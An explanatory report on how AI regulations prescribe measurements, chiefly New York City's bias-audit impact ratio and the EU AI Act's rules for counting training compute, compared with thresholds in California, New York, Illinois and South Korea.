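# Compute and Evaluation Methods Mandated by AI Regulation: Choosing, Applying and Reporting Them

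## How a law can prescribe a measurement

Some laws on artificial intelligence regulate measurement as well as conduct. They specify how a company must count the computation that went into a model, or which statistics an audit of an AI tool must contain, and they attach legal consequences to the result. A mandated method is a way of counting, testing or calculating that a law, rule or official guideline prescribes or treats as sufficient. Best practice is the method competent specialists would choose for the same question if no law prescribed one. Where the two differ, a person can follow the law exactly, calculate correctly, and still give readers a false impression.

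New York City requires a yearly bias audit of tools that score job applicants. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to find the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample, then divide it by the highest group's share. The rule calls the result an impact ratio. In an invented example, a tool scores 500 men and 500 women, and a recruiter interviews the 50 applicants with the highest scores. If 260 men and 240 women score above the median, the shares are 52% and 48%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.92. Suppose that, in the same sample, 35 of the interviews go to men and 15 to women. The interview rates are then 7% and 3%, and their ratio is 0.43. The auditor has to report the 0.92, while knowing that the 0.43 better describes what the tool did to the applicants.

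A case like this involves five parties. The regulator writes or enforces the rule. In New York this is the Department, and for general-purpose AI models in the European Union it is the European Commission, acting through its AI Office. The provider is the company that develops a model or puts it on the market and has the legal duties for it. New York's law instead puts the duty on the employer and none on the tool's vendor, as auditors noted in a 2023 article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The evaluator, who may work inside or outside the provider, runs the test or makes the measurement. The auditor is an independent person or body that checks a claim against stated criteria and reports on it. New York disqualifies anyone who helped to develop or distribute the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The reader of the report may be a job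 applicant, a journalist, a business customer or another regulator, and often has only the published figure to rely on.

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, through a very large amount of arithmetic. One arithmetic step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the number of such steps. The European Commission says in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that it uses training compute because it combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in a single figure that providers can estimate fairly easily. An evaluation measures a system's behaviour. The evaluator gives the system tasks or data under set conditions, then records and scores the output. A threshold is the value at which a legal consequence begins. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a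 general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) is presumed to be a model "with systemic risk", and its provider must then evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

### Five degrees of prescription

Laws differ in how much of the measurement they leave to the person who makes it. New York's impact ratio is a fixed procedure, which leaves the least. The city specifies the statistic, the groups to compare and the figures to publish, and an employer may not use the tool without a bias audit. But the rule lists what an audit must contain "at a minimum", so it does not stop the auditor from adding the 0.43.

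A formula with a permitted error is a looser way to prescribe a measurement. In its guidelines, the European Commission offers formulas for training compute and accepts any estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. It also asks providers to document their assumptions and the uncertainty. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A provider that ignores them may therefore have to defend its reading of the Act to the Commission, which since 2 August 2026 can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

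Some rules list acceptable methods. New York's list of data sources for an audit is closed and binding. The auditor must use records from the tool's real use, either the employer's own or, on certain conditions, records pooled from several employers. Test data are allowed only when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. The EU guidelines describe two ways of estimating compute, one from hardware use and one from the model's architecture, but a provider may choose any other method that stays within the margin.

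A quality standard names no method. Article 55 of the AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). This obligation is legally binding but does not specify which tests to run. The Act also requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" in high-risk AI systems. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) reports that no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or court decision clarifies this phrase, and identifies four choices that must still be made: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and where to set the pass mark. In the paper's running example, a melanoma detection tool can miss fewer cancers if it raises more false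 alarms, and the word "appropriate" does not determine the right balance. The paper warns that developers may fall back on superficial performance figures.

The loosest degree of prescription, at least on paper, is a voluntary code or standard that gives a legal benefit to those who follow it. The main example is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. If a provider signs, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether the provider follows the code, and may count the commitments in the provider's favour when setting a fine. A provider that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the provider's own measures with those in the code, so the code is still a benchmark for providers that haven't signed it. The Commission also warns that these providers may receive more requests for information.

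### Where the prescription sits

The precision of a method doesn't indicate how legally binding it is. The EU's exact formulas for calculating compute are in a non-binding document, while the vague term "state of the art" is in a statute. Readers of a mandated result therefore need to know which kind of instrument contains the method.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Position of someone who does not follow it |
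|---|---|---|
| Statute (the AI Act; New York's Local Law 144) | A legislature | In breach of the law |
| Regulation, in the sense of an agency's rule (New York's rule on bias audits) | An agency, under powers from a statute | In breach of the duty that the rule spells out |
| Guideline (the EU guidelines on general-purpose models) | The regulator, to explain how it reads the statute | Not in breach for that reason, but exposed to the regulator's reading |
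| Code of practice | Drafters working under the statute; in the EU, the AI Office and a board of member states assess whether it is adequate | Free to comply by other means, and expected to explain them |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Free to comply by other means, without the legal presumption that the standard carries |

The AI Act is formally named "Regulation (EU) 2024/1689", but it belongs in this table's row for statutes because the European Parliament and the Council passed it as legislation.

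Harmonised standards carry the strongest benefit of any voluntary instrument. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a system that complies with the standard enjoys a "presumption of conformity". Public authorities then have to disprove conformity, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A code of practice gives no such presumption. According to the European Ombudsman, EU product legislation has since 1985 set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. For AI, much of that detail is late. The Commission has asked for standards on ten subjects for high-risk systems, including accuracy and robustness, and it expected the first of them in 2026. By July of that year, the European Parliament and Council were citing the "delayed preparation of standards" as one of their reasons for amending the Act, in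 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

If standards fail to arrive or are inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself. *Article 41*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, extends the presumption of conformity to these specifications, although the Commission's FAQ describes the presumption as unique to harmonised standards. Common specifications are only weakly voluntary, because a provider that does not follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

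### How a mandated method can depart from best practice

A departure is a difference between the mandated method and best practice, and whether there is one depends on the question being asked. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin and Guo, 2026) uses the case of automated driving to describe a recurring error, in which people read data collected for monitoring or compliance as a comparison between systems. A complete list of crashes may be what an authority needs to investigate each one, but it does not rank two fleets if one drove mostly on motorways and the other in city traffic. Specialists may also disagree about what best practice is. The Commission expects external evaluators of general-purpose models to use inconsistent methods at first, and in that situation a claim that the law departs from best practice needs separate justification.

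With that caution, departures come in five kinds.

A law may prescribe a method that measures only a proxy for the property the regulator cares about. The clearest example is training compute, which the European Commission concedes is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Under its guidelines, the indicative criterion for a general-purpose model is that it can generate language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. A model that took 10²⁴ FLOP and can only transcribe speech meets this criterion but is not general-purpose, so the Commission has to exclude it through an exception. Evaluations under a quality standard can have the same fault. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found no coverage of abilities such as evading human oversight or self-replication, so a provider could run all of those benchmarks correctly and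 still have no evidence about the risk the regulator had in mind.

A prescribed method can also have the wrong scope. Developers often make a small model by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger one. Under the EU guidelines, the small model's provider need not count the compute that went into the larger model. Someone trying to find out how much computation contributed to the small model's abilities would want that figure, and may not realise it is missing.

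A rule can also prescribe a poor procedure. In the opening case, the rule specifies the right kind of quantity and the right applicants, but its cutoff is poor because it stays at the median whether the recruiter interviews half of the applicants or one in twenty.

Many prescribed figures come without any measure of statistical uncertainty. In the Department's own worked example, three of the four men in one group scored above the median, as did two of the four women in another, which gives impact ratios of 1.00 and 0.67. One more high-scoring woman would have erased the difference. The example gives no margin of error, and the rule does not require one. *Measurement Without Validity* argues that a benchmark result without evidence of its reliability, such as how far different raters agree, is incomplete in the same way as a clinical reading from an unvalidated instrument. This strict standard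 seems hard to dispute for a ratio based on groups of four people.

Finally, the method may be out of date. The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP because developers at the time used roughly that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. Its own examples show that the link between compute and model size is loose. A model with 600 million parameters exceeds the threshold, at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Another with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, falls below it at 7.5 × 10²². If developers keep training small models on more text, the threshold will drift further from the model size it was meant to represent. The Commission has said that it will review the guidelines as technology changes, but the current threshold applies until then.

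### Departure and deviation

A departure comes from whoever wrote the rule, while a deviation comes from an evaluator or developer who uses something other than the mandated method. An auditor who reports only the 0.92 has not deviated, but the departure still affects the number the reader sees. An auditor who reports only the 0.43 has deviated, and the employer still lacks the audit that the city requires, even though the number is better. Reporting both avoids the deviation and makes the departure visible. The 0.43 is then a supplementary result, meaning one obtained by a better or different method and reported beside the mandated one.

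The consequences of deviating from a method depend on how strictly the law prescribes it. Omitting a calculation that New York requires is a breach. A provider can lawfully stay out of the EU code of practice but has to explain itself. Estimating training compute with a better formula than the Commission's is not a deviation, provided that the estimate stays within the 30% margin. A deviation does not always bring the result closer to best practice. An auditor might drop the median ratio because it does not reflect how the employer uses the tool, or because it was unfavorable to the client, and a reader who sees only the replacement figure cannot tell which.

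## Counting training compute under the EU guidelines

Whether a provider has the AI Act's heaviest duties for a general-purpose model depends first on the provider's own estimate of the model's training compute. The annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines specifies which computation to include and exclude, two formulas for adding it up, and how much error the estimate may contain. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, addresses the same questions. It is outside advice and does not state the Commission's position, but it is a useful comparison for the annex because it describes how specialists estimate compute without a regulator's instructions.

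The Commission first published the guidelines as a draft and planned to adopt them formally after translation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). The official copy is available in all 24 EU languages on the European Commission's web page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). On 25 August 2026, that page still had only the July 2025 documents.

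### Two thresholds and two ways of counting

The lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, is part of the Commission's indicative criterion for a general-purpose model, which also requires that the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The consultation draft set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* reports that the final version added the condition about language, images and video. The Commission explains the tenfold increase in a footnote. Several reference models in the draft had taken less than 10²³ FLOP to train, but academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research, so the Commission decided that they did not represent the models the Act should cover.

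One response to the consultation, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, accepts compute as an imperfect proxy, arguing that the obvious alternative, the volume of training data, is worse because the quality of data matters more than the amount. It also asks for the option of a capability-based test. The Commission has so far said only that it may take benchmarks into account in future.

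The law presumes that a model above the upper threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, poses systemic risk, because it assumes such a model is at least as capable as the most advanced models. The provider may try to rebut this presumption. Erben and colleagues thought the threshold was too low by 2025 because it would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and they recommended 10²⁶. The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

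A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

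The European Commission also defines "training compute" differently for the two main thresholds. For the lower one, it counts only the computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the upper one, it counts cumulative training compute, which includes other work that improves the model, such as generating training data. A model can therefore have two correct totals, and a published figure means little unless the provider says which one it is.

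A provider should first estimate its compute before the large pre-training run, the long initial training on a broad body of data. The Commission reasons that providers plan and allocate their hardware before this run, so they can know roughly how much compute they will use. Erben and colleagues likewise placed the earliest reliable estimate between a few days and two weeks before training. If the estimate is above 10²⁵, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, the provider should keep tracking compute even after release, because the Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model's life. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and describe the method. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* require providers to submit it through a secure platform called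 EU SEND.

### What goes into the cumulative count

According to recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, the cumulative count covers activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The European Commission considers an exhaustive list impossible because techniques change too quickly. Its general rule is to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, and it gives examples of what to include and exclude.

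| Computation | In the count? | Reason the Commission gives |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps that update the model's parameters | Yes | Covered by the general rule |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes | The provider could not have selected the good samples without generating the rest |
| Training other weights (parameters) that the provider merges into the model or starts from | Yes | None stated |
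| Generating synthetic data that is public | Not needed | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | Not needed | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | Not needed | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | Not needed | None stated |
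| Training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores the main model's answers | Not needed | None stated |
| Recomputing activations (intermediate results) to save memory | Not needed | None stated |

The Commission lists compute that "need not be included", but providers may still include some or all of it under the guidelines. Two careful providers can therefore publish different totals for identical training runs.

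The rules draw their oddest boundaries around synthetic data, meaning text or other model-generated material used in training. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. If the experiment fails and the provider discards all 100, it counts none of that computation. Keeping one sample instead of none can therefore add the computation for the whole batch. The distinction between public and private data is stranger, because a model learns the same things from a dataset whether or not outsiders can download it. The Commission does not specify when the data must become public, so it is unclear whether a provider could publish it after training to lower its count.

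Erben and colleagues would not count any compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. A provider can store such data and train other models on it, so they see its production as closer to building a dataset than to training a model. They also note that this compute is hard to check. The makers of UltraFeedback, a dataset for teaching models which answers people prefer, used 17 models, many of them closed systems whose compute outsiders don't know. A provider who buys private data may be unable to find out how many samples the seller rejected. But they acknowledge that the legislators named synthetic data generation in recital 111, which the Commission could hardly ignore. The Commission's exception for public data solves a practical problem of identification but does not make the total a better indicator of what the model can do.

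Merged weights raise a similar conflict. Developers sometimes average the parameters of several trained models into one, or build a larger model out of existing ones. The Commission counts the compute used to produce all of the combined weights. Erben and colleagues agree when the models were specialised on different data, provided that a shared base is counted only once, but they warn that capabilities rise much less than the compute. For a larger model assembled from pre-trained ones, they would count only the largest component. If a provider joined ten models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each, the Commission's rule would give 10²⁶ FLOP and theirs would give 10²⁵. They concede that a provider could exploit their rule by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's sum is harder to exploit but is a weaker indicator of capability.

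### Counting from the hardware

For an estimate from hardware use, the European Commission gives this formula:

C = N · L · H · U

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of graphics processors (GPUs) or other chips, and L is the number of seconds they run. H is the peak theoretical speed of one chip, in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the average share of that peak that the chips achieve. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results. If the cluster contains several types of chip, H is their average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type.

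Three of these terms are easy to establish from purchase records, logs and data sheets, but utilisation is harder. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data from memory and for earlier calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for training language models.

The Commission's own example shows how much the estimate depends on utilisation. It estimates the compute of a language model whose developer reported 370,000 hours on H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip with a peak of 989 TFLOP per second (a TFLOP is 10¹² FLOP). The Commission assumes 50% utilisation. The product is about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which the Commission prints as 6.5 × 10²³. If the true utilisation had been below 35%, a figure well inside the usual range, the estimate would have fallen outside the Commission's 30% margin.

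### Counting from the architecture

The other method counts the operations that the model's design requires. In general, the provider multiplies the number of training passes by the number of operations in each. For some large language models the European Commission offers a shortcut:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, including repeats. One of the Commission's reference models was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

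The six is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model processes the token and makes a prediction, which takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the training software works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, which takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP. Erben and colleagues note that when a developer freezes some parameters and trains only the others, each frozen parameter needs 4 FLOP per token instead of 6, because the software can skip calculating its change.

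Providers can use the shortcut before training begins, since they know the planned size of the model and its dataset. Outsiders usually cannot use it, because developers tend to treat both numbers as trade secrets. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it reveals less about the model and a cloud company could in principle confirm the figures.

### One model on both sides of the threshold

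Suppose a provider trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens. The shortcut gives 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (8 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the upper threshold. If training used 10,000 H100s for 28 days (2.42 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, the hardware formula gives 10,000 × 2.42 million × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40, also about 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| What the provider counts | Estimate in FLOP | Position |
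|---|---|---|
| 6PD | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | Below 10²⁵ |
| Hardware formula, 40% utilisation | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | Below 10²⁵ |
| Hardware formula, 53% utilisation, with recomputation | 1.27 × 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁵ |
| 6PD plus generation of 2 trillion private synthetic tokens | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁵ |
| 6PD, after publication of the same synthetic data | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | Below 10²⁵ |

The 53% comes from a common way of saving memory. Instead of storing all the activations that the backward pass needs, developers can discard them and run the forward pass again. If they do this for the whole model, each token costs 8 FLOP per parameter instead of 6. The chips then run at 53% of their capacity, although only 40% goes into operations that the European Commission requires providers to count. The Commission defines U as the average percentage of GPU utilisation and doesn't mention excluding recomputation there, so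 an engineer who copies the figure from a monitoring tool may report 1.27 × 10²⁵. The guidelines permit that figure, but the provider would then have to notify the Commission of a model whose count it could have kept below the threshold.

In the rows about synthetic data, an earlier version of the model generated 2 trillion of the 8 trillion training tokens. Generating a token needs only a forward pass, so this takes 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8 × 10²³ FLOP. That brings the total to 1.04 × 10²⁵, which the provider would report to two significant figures as 1.0 × 10²⁵, making it look exactly at the threshold. If the provider had kept only one token in ten, it would have generated 20 trillion to obtain its 2 trillion, adding 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead. If the data were public, nothing would be added in either case.

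The agreement between the first two rows is weaker evidence than it seems, because engineers usually calculate the 40% utilisation from the training speed. They multiply the tokens processed per second by 6P, then divide by the cluster's peak speed. If the provider puts this value into the hardware formula, the number of chips, their peak speed and the training time cancel out, leaving 6PD. The second estimate then only checks the arithmetic of the first. An independent check needs a utilisation figure from the chips' own counters, and that figure includes recomputation.

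Erben and colleagues want providers to report both estimates and take their geometric mean, the square root of their product. In an annex to the study, they recommend the harmonic mean instead, without explaining the change. Among 23 models with enough published information, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. For the invented model, the geometric mean of 9.6 × 10²⁴ and 1.27 × 10²⁵ is 1.10 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. But the two methods estimate different quantities, and the mean corresponds to neither, whereas averaging makes sense for estimates of the same quantity with independent errors. The Commission lets the provider choose one method, which seems the better rule as long as the provider says what it counted.

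### The 30% margin

The European Commission allows a 30% margin of error in estimates of training compute because precise estimates can be hard to obtain, for example before training is complete. It measures the margin from the figure the provider reports, and it expects the provider's documentation to state the method, assumptions and uncertainty.

For the invented model, a 30% margin around 9.6 × 10²⁴ gives a range from 6.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.25 × 10²⁵, which includes the 10²⁵ threshold. The same is true of any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵, so a provider in that band can follow the guidelines and still not know whether its model is above or below the threshold. The legal consequence still depends only on the estimate, so a provider at 9.6 × 10²⁴ monitors its use of compute and does not notify. Requiring two significant figures makes the estimate seem more precise. A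 reader who sees the Commission's sample figure of 2.3 × 10²⁵ could easily miss that the guidelines allow the true value to be anywhere from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 3.0 × 10²⁵.

The wording leaves some room for a provider to understate its figure. A provider that believes the true value is 1.2 × 10²⁵ could report 9.6 × 10²⁴ and say that this is within 30% of what it believes. The Commission's stated purpose of allowing for difficulties in estimating counts against that reading, since this provider had none. The provider would also have to show in its documentation where the lower number came from.

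Erben and colleagues proposed a different allowance that would exempt techniques from detailed tracking if together they used less than 20% of the total compute, but the Commission did not include it. The provider of the hypothetical model must therefore count the 8 × 10²³ FLOP used for synthetic data. This is only about 8% of the model's total, but including it changes the model's legal position.

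Regulators would find the 30% margin hard to enforce. Two estimates that differ by a factor of more than 1.86 cannot both be within 30% of the true value, but an earlier analysis cited by Erben and colleagues found that honest estimates differed by up to a factor of two. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a discrepancy as evidence of non-compliance when it exceeds a factor of ten. The Commission will therefore depend heavily on the provider's records of its assumptions.

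### Models that activate only some of their parameters

Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only a few of the model's subnetworks, called experts, for each token. Erben and colleagues therefore take P to be the number of active parameters. The European Commission defines P as the total number of parameters. This is correct for the "dense" models to which its shortcut applies, because they use every parameter on every token.

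A reader who overlooks the word "dense" might enter a model's total parameters instead of its active ones. If the invented model had 200 billion parameters in total but activated only 20 billion for each token, the correct result would be 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and entering the total would make it ten times too high. A provider may use the active parameters because the guidelines accept any accurate method, and the inflated figure would fall outside the 30% margin.

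### Long texts

Transformers, the standard design for language models, compare each token with the tokens before it. This step, called attention, takes more compute as the text gets longer, and the 6PD formula leaves it out. The European Commission considers the omission negligible for "large" models, which a footnote defines as those with significantly more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Read literally, this definition covers practically every language model. A model with one billion parameters would still count as large with an input of several hundred million tokens.

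Judging by the arithmetic, the footnote should refer to the model's width, the number of values the model uses to represent each token. A standard transformer has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, so a forward pass takes about twice that many operations per token. Attention adds about 2 × layers × width × text length operations. Dividing the second amount by the first gives text length ÷ (12 × width), so the one twelfth applies to the ratio of text length to width.

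With 110 layers and a width of 12,288, the invented model has the required 200 billion parameters. If all its training texts are 8,000 tokens long, attention adds 5.4% and raises the total from 9.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.01 × 10²⁵. The provider would then have to notify if it used the more exact formula, but not if it used the shortcut. With texts of 131,000 tokens, attention would add 89%, and the shortcut's estimate would be far outside the margin.

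Erben and colleagues recommend the shortcut in most cases. They tested it on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on texts of 131,000. The shortcut gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. This difference is unimportant for a model almost four times over the threshold. They advise a finer formula for models trained mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens. A finer formula would also make sense for any model within a few per cent of the threshold.

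### Low-precision training

Models can be trained with numbers stored in 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit formats. Formats with fewer bits are less precise but faster, since halving the number of bits typically doubles the operations a chip can perform per second. The European Commission wants providers to count all operations equally at any floating-point precision, but gives no reason. Erben and colleagues support the same rule, observing that, for an equal number of operations, a model trained in 32-bit is only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit. Discounting low-precision operations would therefore make the count a worse indicator of capability.

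Under this rule, the provider has to match H to the number format used in training. The 989 TFLOP per second in the worked example is the H100's peak for 16-bit numbers, and the 8-bit peak is about twice as high. If the provider had trained in 8-bit and achieved 40% of that higher peak, the 28 days would have produced about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider who left 989 in the formula would report about half the true amount, which is below a threshold the model had crossed. If a training run mixes formats that can't be separated, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the smallest format and accepting that the result may be too high.

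They are less convincing on very low precision. For BitNet, an experimental design with one-bit parameters, they suggest that the coefficient in 6PD could fall to 0.16. They get this number by dividing six by 38.3, the factor by which BitNet reduces the energy needed for a multiplication and an addition. But BitNet still performs one multiplication and one addition in their calculation, so the number of operations has not changed. If the Commission's rule of equal counting applies to such models at all, the coefficient stays at six.

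### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters so that successful behaviour becomes more likely. The European Commission does not name the technique in its annex. Since the model generates the attempts as data for its own training, the rule on private synthetic data should apply to all of them, including those that are discarded.

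Providers can easily undercount by leaving out the compute used for generation. Suppose that the hypothetical model generates 1 trillion tokens of attempts, and the provider trains it on the best 250 billion. The training takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP and the generation 4 × 10²³. A provider that adds only the 250 billion tokens to D would miss more than half of the additional compute and count 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, when the full total is 1.03 × 10²⁵. Generation can exceed training by much more than this. For AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, Erben and colleagues estimate that generating a move took 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on it took 10¹¹, a ratio of 540 to 1.

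The Commission excludes the compute for training a reward model but does not address the compute for running one to score tokens. Under its general rule, this compute should probably count, because the scores contribute to the main model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues reach the same conclusion for auxiliary models that do not change during training. If the reward model were as large as the invented model, scoring the trillion tokens would add another 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

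The hardware method counts all of this compute in principle, but it cannot separate processes that share a chip. If a developer generates attempts in 8-bit and trains in 16-bit on the same GPUs, the utilisation figure covers both and no single peak speed is correct. The architecture method can count each process separately if the developer recorded how many tokens went through each.

These details matter more as developers spend a larger share of compute after pre-training. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, took about 1% as much compute as pre-training for Llama 3.1 405B. For DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, they put the share of all training after pre-training at about 20%. They say they probably would not have foreseen this shift a year earlier, and that developers publish too little about reinforcement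 learning to support definitive guidance on how to measure it.

Even an exact compute count may not reflect how much later training changes a model's abilities. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which specialised training raised a small model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68%, with about 2% more compute. A 2% increase in compute would barely change the figure a provider reports to the Commission.

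## Why one model has different compute totals under different laws

A provider that offers the same model in several places may have to recount the model's compute under each law. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea all set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's upper threshold. Legislators copied this number from a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, but added little about how to count operations, so the laws agree less on how to measure compute than on the threshold.

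### One threshold in four laws

The three American states define a frontier model in nearly the same way. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies to an earlier model. California's SB 53 counts the same compute, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template that the three states now share.

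New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute, as well as any model distilled from one of these. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended law drops both the cost condition and the distillation rule. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

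Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to an AI system that meets three conditions: its cumulative training compute reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, it uses state-of-the-art technology, and it risks a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety and fundamental rights. The compute threshold is in a decree that the president signed on 21 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*). The government revised the decree in July, but the changes summarised in MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) concern matters such as public procurement and support for start-ups.

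The details of the Korean count are in a separate ministerial notice, which was still a draft when BSA (2026), an association of software companies, commented on it on 24 August. Under the draft, a company counts all training-related computation, including data preprocessing and fine-tuning, but may leave out computation that did not contribute substantially to an actual improvement in performance.

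| Law | Threshold and start | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Distillation | Synthetic data | Calculation method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations; in force since January 2026 | Counted | No rule | No rule | None |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same number; from January 2027 | Counted | Original rule removed | No rule | None |
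| Illinois, SB 315 | Same number; first duties in 2027, risk framework in 2028 | Counted | No rule | No rule | None |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act and decree | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, plus two other conditions; in force since January 2026 | Counted in the draft notice, fine-tuning by name | No specific rule that BSA reports | Possibly counted as "training-related" | Draft notice describes what to count; BSA reports no formula |

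The last column probably matters most in practice. None of the three states gives a formula, an allowed margin of error or a rule on rounding. A developer could reasonably use the European Commission's two formulas, since specialists already use them. Using the Commission's exclusions is riskier because they interpret a different law. If an American developer reports a total below 10²⁶ that leaves out, say, the compute used to generate public synthetic data, the state definitions don't clearly permit or forbid the omission.

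Crossing the compute threshold also has different consequences in different places. California, Illinois and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A developer with less revenue therefore has fewer duties than one above that amount with an identical model.

### A distilled model

Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model with 500 billion parameters. The model then generates 10 trillion tokens of text, which the developer keeps private and uses to train a second model with 50 billion parameters. By the Commission's shortcut, training the second model takes 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating the text takes 2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times as much.

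Under the EU guidelines, the small model's total is 1.3 × 10²⁵, which includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data but not the compute used to train the large model. That total triggers the presumption that the small model poses systemic risk. In California, the natural reading of "original training run" gives 3 × 10²⁴. Including synthetic data generation would raise this to 1.3 × 10²⁵, still far below the state's threshold. The Korean draft could support either figure, and both are below its threshold. The small model's total would exceed 10²⁶ only if it included the large model's training, which would bring it to about 2.1 × 10²⁶.

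New York's original rule would have avoided this calculation. It covered the use of a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model "with similar capabilities", as quoted in A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The smaller model's own compute was irrelevant under that wording, but someone would have had to decide through testing how similar the two models' capabilities were. A compute threshold normally postpones such testing.

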